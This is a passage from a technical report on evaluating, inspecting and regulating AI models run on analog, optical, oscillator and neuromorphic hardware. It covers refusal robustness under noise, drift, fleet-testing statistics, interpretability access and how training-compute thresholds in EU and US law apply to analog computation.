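The ± figures are standard deviations over ten simulations with different random errors. They indicate only roughly how much chips would differ, partly because the rotations also varied between simulations. In the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on phase-change memory, the method raised accuracy from 61.3% to 73.7% and reduced the standard deviation from 3.1 points to 0.1, though over only three simulations. If real chips behave this way, testing one adapted chip would give a good estimate of average accuracy, but testing one unadapted chip would be unreliable.

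### Do refusals weaken before general ability?

These results don't settle whether a model on an analog chip refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the digital original. Feng and colleagues, and Karfakis and Gupta, tested mathematics, knowledge and common sense. Büchel and colleagues included safety among their tests, but they mainly compared their results with those of 4-bit digital models. Matching a 4-bit model is reassuring only if that model still refuses as reliably as the full-precision one.

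Some refusals may be fragile because a model that writes token by token often commits itself to refusing or helping in its first few words. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, weight noise reduced the log-odds of the correct token against its closest rival by at most 0.541, which divides the odds by about 1.7. If a model starts a refusal with 60% probability and a helpful answer with 40%, the odds of refusal are 1.5 to 1, and a shift that large would make the helpful answer more likely. At 95% to 5%, the odds would only drop from 19 to 1 to about 11 to 1. Noise of this size would mostly affect borderline requests, and it could also make the model refuse some harmless ones.

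Retraining might restore general ability more fully than refusals. In Büchel and colleagues' method, the model learns from text it wrote itself. If that text contains few dangerous requests, the retrained copy gets little practice at refusing them. The rotation method doesn't have this weakness, because it reduces hardware errors without teaching the model anything new. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) also avoids retraining the full model, but any method that trains new parameters could have the same weakness, depending on its training data.

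An evaluator could run safety and ability tests on the digital original and then on the same set of analog chips, to compare how much each result changes. The comparison should count failures. If refusals of dangerous requests fall from 98% to 94%, dangerous answers triple, from 2% to 6%. With 500 dangerous requests, the standard error at 94% is about 1.1 points, so a 4-point drop would be detectable.

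Noise can also make a model more robust. Büchel and colleagues found that their noise-trained models also worked well on low-precision digital chips. On the MATH-500 test, the models gained up to 4.74% over comparable 4-bit models when both could use extra computation to answer. Noise that changes at every run might hinder an attacker searching for the exact wording that makes a model misbehave, because the same wording would not always work. Fixed errors give less protection. Because they differ between chips, an attack developed on one chip may fail on another, but a chip that resists an attack in testing doesn't prove that others will.

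### How drift changes a score

Drift can lower a network's accuracy by several points within a day. In *CiMBA*, Simon, Boybat and colleagues (2025) designed an analog chip for reading DNA. A portable sequencing machine produces an electrical signal as a DNA strand passes through a tiny pore, and a neural network translates the signal into the letters A, C, G and T. They simulated about 11 days of drift in phase-change memory. They also programmed the network's weights into a physical array, measured them over one day, and ran the network with the measured values.

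The standard network, Dorado Fast, lost more than 7% accuracy in both the simulation and the hardware test. Its first layer was especially sensitive because each of its sums uses only five weights, so individual errors have little chance to cancel. Moving that layer, with only 80 weights, to a digital processor reduced the loss to 4.17%. A redesigned network with larger layers lost 1.96%. Training with simulated noise had recovered most of the accuracy lost in the move to analog, but not the accuracy lost to drift, which a test immediately after programming would have missed.

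Networks differ widely in how well they tolerate drift. When Karfakis and Gupta simulated five days without reprogramming, using their rotation method, their vision models lost at most 1.7 points, but the language model Qwen3-1.7B lost more. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024) simulated up to ten years of drift for a small language model that answers questions about a text. With a correction for average drift, the model still scored 85.36 out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones.

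Li and colleagues leave the main weights W on the analog chip and add two small digital matrices, A and B, so that a layer computes

y = xW + xAB

Only the matrices A and B are trained, and they make up about 1% of the model's parameters. If drift becomes a problem, an operator can train a new A and B elsewhere and load them without rewriting the analog cells. But the new matrices can change what the model does, so the operator should treat the result as a new version and test it again.

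The simplest remedy, which Simon and colleagues suggest, is to write the original weights to the chip again. Rewriting introduces new programming errors, so for testing purposes a refreshed chip is like another chip of the same design. A test of that chip alone before the refresh therefore no longer covers it, but a test of many chips does if the writing procedure is the same.

### Devices that learn in use

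A device that learns in use can change far more than a chip whose weights only drift, and reloading its original weights would erase what it has learned. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that such devices are hard to freeze, copy or inspect, and that very small differences in their weights can change how the whole network behaves. An evaluator would at least want to know how much a device has changed since its last test.

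For this purpose, Kashif and colleagues propose a weight-change ratio. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag when their learning rule changes a connection. The chip would check these flags after every N uses and record

weight-change ratio = number of weights changed / total number of weights

A low, steady ratio would mean that the model is mostly frozen. A sudden rise could mean that it is learning, that its inputs have changed, or that someone has tampered with it. An operator could restrict any device whose ratio exceeds a set limit, without reading out its weights.

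The ratio measures how many weights changed, but not the size or importance of the changes, so a tiny adjustment to a weight counts as much as a complete reversal. In a device with a million weights, changing the 50 that matter most for a safety behaviour gives a ratio of only 0.005%, while harmless adjustments to 10% of the weights would trigger an alarm.

Slow learning can also stay below any limit. Suppose the same device changes 100 weights in each period, a ratio of 0.01%. After 10,000 periods it has made a million changes, as many as it has weights, with no unusual reading. A running total would help reveal this, but it would also make changes that cancel each other look like a large shift. The ratio doesn't count drift or temperature changes, because only the learning rule raises the flags.

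The operator could cover some of these gaps with a regular behavioural check, giving the device a fixed set of questions every day and comparing the answers with those from the full test. If the device allows it, the operator should switch off learning during the check so that the questions don't become training data. The ratio could then trigger extra checks, but a low ratio alone would not justify relying on a test result for longer.

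### Testing a fleet

Suppose a developer gives one chip the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, and it answers 75% correctly. The standard error from the limited number of questions is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,319) = 0.012

or 1.2 points. If chips differ from one another with a standard deviation of 3 points, the uncertainty about the average chip is √(1.2² + 3²) = 3.2 points. Ten times as many questions on the same chip would only reduce this to 3.0. Dividing the original 1,319 questions among ten chips, about 132 each, would reduce it to 1.5 points without any extra questions.

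A few chips can perform badly even when the average score is good. In this example, if the scores follow a bell curve, about one chip in 44 scores more than 6 points below average. For safety, the developer may want to show that fewer than 1% of chips fail a test. If exactly 1% fail, the chance that n randomly chosen chips all pass is 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 299, so if 299 chips all pass, the developer can have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If one chip fails, the developer needs to test 473 chips in total, with no second failure, to reach the same confidence.

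Each chip also has to answer enough requests for its pass to be reliable. If the limit is one dangerous answer per 1,000 dangerous requests, a chip must give 2,995 safe answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that it is below the limit. Testing 299 chips this way takes about 900,000 answers. A chip exactly at the limit still has a 5% chance of passing, so the number of chips to test rises from 299 to 314.

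These numbers assume a random sample of the whole fleet. If all 299 chips come from one production batch, the result applies only to that batch. When one copy of a model is spread over several chips, the developer has to count complete machines instead of individual chips. For a model that fills a 16-chip cluster, 299 machines means 4,784 chips.

A short check of every chip can help the operator choose which chips get the full safety test. At steps A and B, where a digital master copy exists, the operator can run the same few inputs through each chip and the master copy and compare the outputs. The full test then covers a random sample plus the chips that deviate most. The short check finds chips with unusually large errors, but it can't rule out a fault that only other inputs would reveal.

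At step C, each device may have learned something different, so there may be no shared original to compare them with. Testing 299 devices then shows how reliably the training procedure produces safe devices, and the result applies to other devices only if they go through the same procedure.

### When to test again

How much testing is necessary after a change depends on whether the original test already covered that kind of variation.

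| Event | What may have changed | Test needed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator loads the same file into another chip | Programming errors and defects | Short check, if the fleet test covered many chips |
| The operator rewrites the weights to remove drift | Programming errors | Short check, if the fleet test covered many chips |
| The chip becomes older or hotter than any chip in the test | Stored values, unevenly across cells | Full test of a sample in the new conditions |
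| The operator loads new corrections or small digital matrices | Possibly the model's behaviour | Full test of a sample |
| The manufacturer changes the cells, converters or writing procedure | The size and pattern of the errors | New fleet test |
| A device learns in use | The model itself | Regular checks of that device, and a full test after a large change |

Drift in phase-change memory slows over time, so tests can become less frequent. Tests at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours would cover more than a year. If the operator rewrites the weights every week, the fleet test only has to include chips whose weights are up to a week old, at their highest and lowest operating temperatures.

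## Can researchers still inspect what happens inside the model?

On today's hybrid analog chips, researchers can inspect a model almost as closely as on a GPU, because these chips convert the result of every matrix multiplication into digital numbers. They can see much less in a machine that computes with light or oscillations from start to finish. Researchers also usually look for a model's features in its exact digital version, and nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether those features are still present when the model runs on an analog chip.

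### What interpretability methods need

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to know how. The researcher usually starts by recording the model's activations and looking for a pattern that appears when the text mentions French places. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as French landmarks.

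A feature can be active when the text mentions French places without affecting the model's answer. To test whether it affects the answer, the researcher sets the feature to zero during a run and checks whether "Paris" becomes less likely. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to predict which words a feature should promote, then deletes the feature to check the prediction. This method needs the weights as well as the activations.

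Deleting features one at a time is slow, so researchers also use gradients, which estimate how a small change in each activation would affect a score. If the score equals 2h_1 − h_2, its gradient is 2 for h_1 and −1 for h_2, so raising h_1 by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all activations in one backward pass.

Researchers also repeat a run with one thing changed. They might run "The Colosseum is in" and replace one layer's activations with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that layer carries the relevant information. One pair of runs is enough on a computer that repeats exactly, but noisy hardware needs more. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the replacement shifts it by 0.05, researchers need about 32 pairs for the shift to be twice its standard error.

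| Machine | Read activations | Change them | Get gradients | Repeat a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbar with digital steps between layers | Yes | Yes | On a digital copy, or on the chip with extra circuits | Nearly, apart from read noise |
| Optical chip that converts to digital after each layer | Yes | Yes | On a digital twin, or with extra detectors | Nearly |
| Optical chip that keeps the signal as light | With extra detectors or many runs | Only where the chip has an adjustable part | On a digital twin, or with extra detectors | Nearly |
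| Physical oscillator chip | Final phases, others at extra cost | Only if circuits can set the phases | On a digital twin, or by nudging in some designs | Only if circuits can set the starting phases |
| Simulated oscillators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Memory crossbars

Researchers can read a crossbar's outputs with little extra work, because the converters at its edge already turn each column's current into a digital number. The number is rounded, but the next step of the model receives the same rounded number, so researchers see the value the model uses. A digital processor can also change the number before passing it on.

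Recording these values takes memory and data traffic, but no new converters. Llama-3 8B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which passes 4,096 numbers per token to the next. At 16 bits per number, recording them all takes about 262 kilobytes per token.

Gradients are harder to get because backpropagation sends signals through the same weights in the opposite direction. The crossbar therefore needs input and output circuits on both sets of wires, and a chip built only for inference has little use for the extra circuits. The gradients are also noisy. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* treats errors in both the forward and backward multiplications as a problem that training has to handle.

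The researcher can instead calculate the gradients on a digital copy of the model, using the recorded activations. But the chip's weights differ slightly from the intended weights in the copy. With independent weight errors of 15%, as on the flash cluster, each backward multiplication would typically be off by about 15%, and the errors would build up over many layers.

Researchers may lose this access if chips keep their signals analog through several layers. Such a chip would save energy by skipping conversions between analog and digital, which are the points where researchers can now read and change activations.

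### Optical chips

An ordinary light detector measures the power of light but not its phase. Freiberger and colleagues model the detector's current as proportional to |a|², where a describes both the amplitude and the phase of the light. Two waves of amplitude 1 therefore give the same reading on separate detectors, whatever their phases. But if the next layer adds the waves, the result has a power of 4 when they are in step and zero when they are exactly out of step. A researcher who has only the two readings can't tell what the next layer will compute.

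Some optical machines avoid this problem. Microsoft's optical computer represents numbers by brightness, so its detectors capture all the relevant information. The chip in *A compact butterfly-style silicon photonic-electronic neural chip for hardware-efficient deep learning* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives each input its own wavelength, which removes the need to detect phase at the outputs. It multiplies in blocks of four inputs and four outputs and sends the results to a computer, so researchers can read them much as they would on a crossbar.

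The problem is most serious on a chip like the one Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe, where light passes through three layers of six channels before it reaches a receiver. Reading the first two layers would mean measuring 12 more channels, each at least twice to get both amplitude and phase. Freiberger and colleagues note that fast detectors take up a lot of chip area and that detectors able to capture phase are even more complicated. Diverting 5% of the light to detectors after each of the two layers would also leave about 90% for the final result, so adding detectors to a finished chip would change the machine being studied.

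Freiberger and colleagues propose a way to recover the internal values with only the final detector. The operator repeats the same input several times with different settings of the adjustable weights that combine the signals. In a simple version, the operator first lets through one signal at a time, which gives its amplitude. Letting through two together gives a power of

|a_1 + a_2|² = |a_1|² + |a_2|² + 2|a_1||a_2| cos(φ_1 − φ_2)

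and therefore the size of the phase difference, but not its sign. Another run with one wave delayed by a quarter of a cycle gives the sign. For 16 signals, this takes 16 + 2 × 15 = 46 runs. The chip has to behave the same way in all of them, and every signal of interest needs its own adjustable weight. Freiberger and colleagues tested their method in simulation, on a network whose signals all lead directly to such weights. Signals deep inside a multi-layer chip usually don't.

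Optical chips can also measure gradients. Hadia and colleagues list on-device backpropagation among the demonstrated methods. Some of these methods require monitoring the light at each component, which Feng, Gu and colleagues consider a costly addition.

### Oscillators

An oscillator chip could produce a correct answer and leave almost no record of the steps that led to it. Un-0, Unconventional AI's simulated image generator, runs its simulated oscillators for a set time, then turns their phases into an image. If a physical version did the same, researchers would see the final phases but not how the oscillators reached them. Recording 16,384 oscillators at 100 moments would take 1.6 million readings per image, instead of the 16,384 needed for the final phases alone.

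Researchers could use fewer circuits by starting 100 runs from the same phases and stopping each at a different moment. This would work only if the chip let them set the starting phases and timing noise were small enough that the 100 runs followed nearly the same path.

Measuring an oscillator can also change the result, because the measuring circuit draws some energy from it and may shift its frequency. The earlier example had two oscillators that only just lock, with K = 0.51 and a frequency difference of 1. If measurement raised the difference to 1.03, locking would require sin φ = 1.03/1.02. No angle has a sine above 1, so the pair would stop locking.

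Some oscillator designs could produce gradients by equilibrium propagation, in which the machine settles once freely and once with its outputs nudged. The gradient for a coupling depends on how much the nudge changes the cosine of the phase gap between the two oscillators it connects. If the gap moves from 30 to 29 degrees, the cosine rises from 0.866 to 0.875, and a measurement error of one degree could hide the change. The method also requires that the machine settles and that its couplings pull equally in both directions. Un-0 doesn't meet these requirements, because the oscillators that encode the request influence the others without being influenced in return.

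### Studying a digital twin instead

A digital twin gives researchers every kind of access they have to a model running on a GPU, but their findings apply to the physical device only if the twin and the device work in the same way.

Feng, Gu and colleagues built a twin of their optical chip by sending representative inputs through the chip at many control settings, recording the outputs, and training a neural network to predict them. They then used the twin to train an image classifier. The physical chip recognised 94.16% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 94.59% in simulation.

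The chip and its simulated twin could have accuracy this close and still make different mistakes. The chip got 5.84% of the digits wrong and the twin 5.41%. If both were tested on the same images, they could disagree on as few as 0.43% of them, or on as many as 11.25% if they never failed on the same image. Comparing answers one by one is more informative. Microsoft's optical computer and its twin, compared this way, agreed 99.8% of the time.

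Even perfect agreement on outputs can hide a different mechanism. Consider two small networks that both add their internal values h_1 and h_2:

Network A: h_1 = x_1 + x_2, h_2 = x_1 − x_2
Network B: h_1 = 2x_1, h_2 = 0

Both networks always output 2x_1, so a researcher can't distinguish them by comparing their outputs, whatever the inputs. But network A uses x_2 internally and network B ignores it. If the researcher blocks h_2 and sets x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 1, network A outputs 4 and network B outputs 6.

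Many such differences are possible in a large model. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that about 86 to 94% of a small random change to a language model's activations typically has no effect on the output, because a layer can change in more independent directions than its outputs respond to. If a twin's internal errors were similarly random, comparing only outputs would miss most of them.

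Hadia and colleagues warn that researchers need to validate both the predictions and the gradients of a learned device model, particularly on inputs unlike its training data. Safety researchers often study behaviour on unusual inputs, where the learned model is least reliable.

Blocking a channel or changing a setting on both the device and the twin is a stronger test than comparing their normal outputs. It works even if nobody can read the device's internal values, as long as the operator can change some of its internal settings. If the twin correctly predicts the effects of many such changes, including combinations not used to build it, researchers have much better reason to trust what they find inside the twin.

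### Do features survive errors in the weights?

If a digital master copy exists, researchers can study the exact model on a GPU. Whether their findings also hold on the chip depends on how the chip's weight errors change the model's internal features.

The closest evidence comes from digital rounding. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of two language models and compared each model's features before and after, using the same sparse autoencoder and the same text for both versions. A feature "survived" if its activity in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9.

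The table below shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The second column gives the cosine similarity between the original and rounded weights, which is 1 if they match perfectly.

| Bits per weight | Similarity of the weights | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9999 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 0.9997 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | 0.9990 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
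| 5 | 0.9956 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 0.9805 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 6 bits, perplexity barely changed, but almost half the features no longer counted as the same as in the original model. Measured another way, the 6-bit model's perplexity was even slightly better than the original's. Most of the affected features had blurred rather than disappeared, and at 6 bits none had a correlation below 0.5. Features with high peak values survived best.

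These percentages depend on the threshold Duan chose. In the smaller model, Pythia-70M, 62% of features survived 6-bit rounding with a threshold of 0.9, but 80% did with a threshold of 0.8. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports a milder effect, with the number of "dead" neurons staying about the same at 4 and 8 bits. Counting dead neurons is a coarser measure, because a neuron can remain active while what it responds to changes.

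Analog errors can be roughly compared with rounding. If every weight has an independent relative error with standard deviation σ, the expected similarity is about 1/√(1 + σ²). The flash cluster's 15% error gives 0.989, which lies between 4-bit and 5-bit rounding. The 7.6% estimated earlier for Joshi and colleagues' phase-change chip gives 0.997, between 5 and 6 bits, and the newer carbon-film cells' 2.5% corresponds to about 7 bits. Büchel and colleagues' retraining results showed that analog errors affect a model differently from rounding, but if they affected features the same way, between 12% and 28% of Gemma's features would survive on the flash chips.

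Researchers who simulated analog noise have looked at attention patterns instead of features. Feng and colleagues studied analog KV caches and found, in one example, that noise reduced the similarity between a model's attention pattern and the original from 1.00 to 0.52. Much of the attention normally goes to a marker at the start of the text, but the noise spread it out.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ABNAT*, simulated analog weight errors in a small 12-layer image-recognition model. Attention stayed close to the original in the first eight layers but changed sharply in the last four. Across noise settings, larger changes in attention came with larger losses of accuracy (correlation 0.96).

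Training a model with noise can make its answers correct again without restoring the way it originally reached them. At a noise level of 0.10, this training raised accuracy from 64.3% to 79.2%, but Yao and colleagues found that models trained this way can reach correct answers "via incorrect attention routes". They therefore added a term to the training objective that penalises attention patterns unlike the original model's. In their tests, this reduced the deviation from those patterns by up to 86% and didn't slow the finished model. A developer who wants earlier interpretability findings to remain valid could use a similar penalty, although matching attention patterns doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model's internal processing matches.

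Researchers could also train a new sparse autoencoder on activations from the analog chip, but its features would be hard to compare with the old ones. Even on identical digital activations, autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, although *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that do recur carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions. A comparison between chips should therefore use one fixed autoencoder, as Duan did.

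The flash cluster that Feng and colleagues tested could already provide data for a direct test, since its activations pass through digital hardware. Researchers still need to run the same text through a GPU and several analog chips, use one autoencoder to compare the features, and delete some features on each machine to see whether the effects match. Without this test, an alarm based on a feature of the digital model might miss cases on the chip or go off too often.

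### Analysing dynamics instead of weights

Kashif and colleagues argue that brain-inspired hardware needs a different kind of inspection. They write that existing methods assume a network computes in regular steps and has features that researchers can consider separately. In a network that communicates by spikes, reconstructing what it attended to would mean matching the spikes of millions of neurons to the microsecond, and people couldn't make sense of the result. They propose studying the system's dynamics: its attractors (the states it tends to settle into), the coupling between its oscillations, how closely its spikes synchronise, and how large a disturbance it can withstand.

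The argument applies to only some of the hardware the paper discusses. The paper's main performance figures come from IBM's NorthPole chip running a language model with 3 billion parameters and 4-bit weights. NorthPole is digital, so researchers could run the same weights on a GPU and inspect the model with existing methods.

Recording spikes can also be practical. If a million neurons each fire ten times a second and each spike takes 8 bytes to log, the log grows by 80 megabytes per second, which an ordinary disk can handle. Getting the data off the chip and interpreting it are harder than storing it.

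Stability is the most useful of the proposed measures for a machine whose weights nobody can read. When two locked oscillators receive a small push, they return to their usual phase gap φ at a rate of 2K cos φ, where K is the coupling strength. With a frequency difference of 1 and K = 1, the rate is 1.73. With K = 0.51, close to the point where they stop locking, the rate is only 0.20, so recovery takes almost nine times as long. An operator could measure the recovery time from outside, and an increase would be a sign that heat or ageing might soon change the machine's behaviour.

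Synchrony tells a researcher less about what a machine is computing. The usual measure treats each phase as an arrow of length 1 and takes the length of the average arrow,

r = (1/N) |Σ_j exp(iθ_j)|

If all phases are equal, r is 1. If they are spread evenly round the circle, r is 0, but it is also 0 if half the oscillators are at 0 degrees and half at 180. Two patterns that encode different images can therefore have the same r. To learn what a pattern means, researchers still have to relate individual phases to inputs and outputs, as they do with activations.

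Similarly, a list of a machine's attractors, the states it can settle into, would not show which of those states are dangerous, and a large network may have too many to list. Un-0 produces its image at a fixed time whether or not its phases have settled, so the image may not correspond to an attractor. In a device that learns while in use, the attractors can move, so researchers would have to repeat the analysis whenever the weight-change ratio or a behavioural check showed a large change.

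Researchers can use all of these methods on simulated dynamics. Unconventional AI published an analysis of Un-0's dynamics that includes ablations (tests that remove or change parts of the model), and released the code for them. It also plotted the paths that images of daisies, volcanoes and other subjects follow as they form. Anyone who downloads the model can therefore pause the simulation, change one phase and continue with everything else unchanged.

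No physical Un-0 chip exists yet, so nobody knows how much of this analysis would apply to one. Once one exists, researchers could start the chip and the simulation from the same phases, stop both at several moments, and compare the phases. They could then change the same coupling in both and check whether the phases shift in the same way.

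## Would training-compute thresholds still catch the models they are meant to catch?

Compute thresholds work as long as developers train their models on digital processors, as nearly all do today. If training moved to crossbars or optical meshes, developers could still calculate how many digital operations the same training would take, but current laws don't clearly require them to. An equivalent count is harder to establish for physical oscillator networks, because it depends on how someone chooses to simulate them.

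### Why regulators count operations

Lawmakers want to identify the most capable models, preferably before release. The EU uses training compute for this because, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it isn't feasible to list precisely the abilities that make a model general-purpose. Training compute combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily, though the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy.

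Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins, because they have to plan and reserve computing power in advance. If the estimate is above the EU threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. A capability test can't give such an early warning, because it needs a trained model.

Training-compute thresholds use the number of operations as a stand-in for capability. Two models with the same design, training data and learning method should be about equally capable whether transistors or light did the multiplying, provided hardware errors don't spoil the training. A threshold meant to catch capable models should therefore include analog computation.

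### The wording of the laws

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. For models that can generate language or turn text into images or video, the Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23, as an indication that the model is general-purpose.

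The Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (European Commission, *Article 3*). A floating-point number is a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of a fixed base. In base 10, for example, a computer could store 6.25 as 625 × 10^−2.

An electric current doesn't have this form, so a strict reader could say that a crossbar performs no floating-point operations between its converters. But the Act sets its threshold for computation "measured in" floating-point operations, which suggests that they are a unit of measurement rather than a requirement about the machine, much as horsepower is used to rate electric motors. On this reading, analog work counts, but someone has to decide how many floating-point operations it equals, because the Act doesn't give a conversion rate.

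American laws use a higher number and slightly broader wording. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a total that includes later fine-tuning by the developer. New York's RAISE Act will use the same wording from 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also uses it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

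The word "integer" helps the case for counting analog work. A crossbar's converters take in and give out whole numbers, such as one of 256 levels for an 8-bit converter, so from the outside the crossbar multiplies integers, with some error. A developer could still argue that the multiplication happens inside the array, where there are no integers.

New York's original text, recorded in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, would have avoided this argument because it referred to "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations only as examples. It also required a compute cost above $100 million. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new definition follows California's, so the narrower wording probably wasn't a decision about analog hardware.

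Congress has not yet passed a comparable federal law. The July 2026 text of Representative Lori Trahan's bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), uses the same "integer or floating-point" wording. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shortens this to "operations", but the bill's own words would count in court. Trahan has since revised the bill. An earlier federal rule, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, also used 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

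| Law or bill | Threshold | Does an analog multiplication count by the letter? | By the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 floating-point operations | Doubtful, unless FLOP is only a unit of measurement | Yes |
| California, New York (as amended) and Illinois | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Arguable, because the converters handle integers | Yes |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Arguable, for the same reason | Yes |
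| New York's original text, since replaced | 10^26 computational operations and a cost above $100 million | Yes | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines make it easier to include analog work in the EU. Developers may use any method they consider accurate to within 30%. One option is to track the hardware:

C = n × L × H × U

where C is the training compute, n the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed in use. The Commission's examples give an H100 GPU a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and assume that training uses half of it. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 100,000 chips.

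The other option is to calculate the operations from the model's design, which requires no information about the chip. The Commission also says that all operations count equally, whatever their floating-point precision, so a developer can't leave out analog work just because it is imprecise. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The American definitions have no comparable formulas.

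### Counting for a large transformer

For large dense transformers, the design used by most language models, the Commission's approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the steps of backpropagation. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass needs two more calculations of the same size, one to send the error back to the previous layer and one to work out how each weight should change. That makes three calculations with two operations each.

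A model with 10^12 parameters and 1.7 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26

operations, just above the American threshold and ten times the EU's. The result is the same for any chip. The model's design can change it a great deal, though. A mixture-of-experts model that used only 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token would need about 5 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

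If a court decided that only digital operations count, the division of work between analog and digital hardware would determine whether the dense model is covered:

| Training method | Operations on digital processors | Above the EU threshold? | Above the US threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully digital | 6ND = 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Physics-aware training, with the forward pass on the device | At least 4ND = 6.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Possibly not |
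| Wu and colleagues' method, with both passes on crossbars and weight changes calculated digitally | About 2ND = 3.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Fully analog | Close to zero | No | No |

Moving a third of the work to analog hardware could be enough to escape the American laws. Nobody has trained a model of this size by any of the three analog methods, and Wu and colleagues' largest network had about 8,000 times fewer parameters. But lawmakers could easily decide now whether analog work counts toward the thresholds, before any developer has an interest in excluding it.

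### What counts as one operation in a crossbar?

A crossbar with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 cells. In one pass, each cell does the equivalent of a multiplication and an addition, so the array does the equivalent of 524,288 operations.

The EU definition could be read in a way that gives a very low count. If a complete matrix-vector product counted as one "mathematical operation", training the trillion-parameter model would take only about 2 × 10^20 operations, below even the 10^23 mark for general-purpose models. A court would be unlikely to accept this reading, since GPU users could make the same argument about their own matrix multiplications.

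A more realistic dispute would be over how to count cells that add no useful work. A layer with 300 inputs and 300 outputs needs only 180,000 operations, although the array could do 524,288. If the designer spreads each weight over four cells to reduce errors, a full array does only 131,072 useful operations per pass. Some chips also feed in an 8-bit number one bit at a time, so one multiplication takes eight passes. With four cells per weight and eight passes, the cells do 32 times as many operations as the network needs. The Commission's 30% margin is far too small to cover that difference.

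Counting operations from the model's design avoids this problem, because it includes only those the network needs. This also works for optical meshes, since a mesh with 64 channels does the equivalent of 8,192 operations per pass, whatever path the light takes.

The equivalent count is a weaker guide to capability when a device learns without backpropagation. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained their optical chip by making random changes to its settings. Each measurement in this method gives only a rough estimate of how to adjust the individual settings, and the estimate gets noisier as the number of settings grows. A large network trained this way would need far more passes to learn as much as it would with backpropagation, so it could cross a threshold while being much less capable than a digital model with the same count.

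### Oscillators have no fixed count

A network of 4,096 oscillators in which each one influences every other has about 16.8 million couplings. To simulate it, a digital computer divides time into small steps and updates every phase at each step. For oscillator i, it has to calculate the sum of K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i), which it can rewrite as

cos θ_i Σ_j K_ij sin θ_j − sin θ_i Σ_j K_ij cos θ_j

Each of the two sums takes one multiplication and one addition per coupling. One step therefore takes about 67 million operations, excluding the much smaller work of calculating 4,096 sines and cosines. A 100-step run takes 6.7 billion.

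If the programmer uses 1,000 steps for the same stretch of time to make the simulation more accurate, the count rises tenfold to 67 billion. A physical network would evolve continuously, without steps. Both simulations describe the same behavior of the same machine, so the machine has no single equivalent operation count. The count also depends on the program, and one that calculated a separate sine for every coupling would need several times as many operations.

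A regulator could choose a convention, such as counting the fewest simulation steps that give equally good outputs. But a better simulation method could then lower the official count for a training run that had already finished. The hardware formula doesn't help either, because an oscillator chip has no natural peak speed in operations per second. Its maker could advertise a high figure based on a slow, careful simulation, then give the regulator a lower figure based on a faster one.

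This isn't yet a practical problem for existing oscillator models. Unconventional AI trained Un-0 in simulation, on digital chips that carried out a definite number of operations. These models are also far below the thresholds. If training takes three times as many operations as running the network, as it does for transformers, the 4,096-oscillator network with 1,000 steps would need about 50 trillion training examples to reach 10^25 operations, or about 40 million passes through the 1.2 million ImageNet pictures.

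### Are thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic chips?

Kashif and colleagues argue more broadly that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic systems. These systems calculate only when a spike arrives, so they perform few floating-point operations, and a spike has no fixed equivalent in FLOP. Powerful neuromorphic systems could therefore escape regulation.

Their main example is IBM's NorthPole, which ran a language model with 3 billion parameters. They compare it with an Nvidia H100 GPU:

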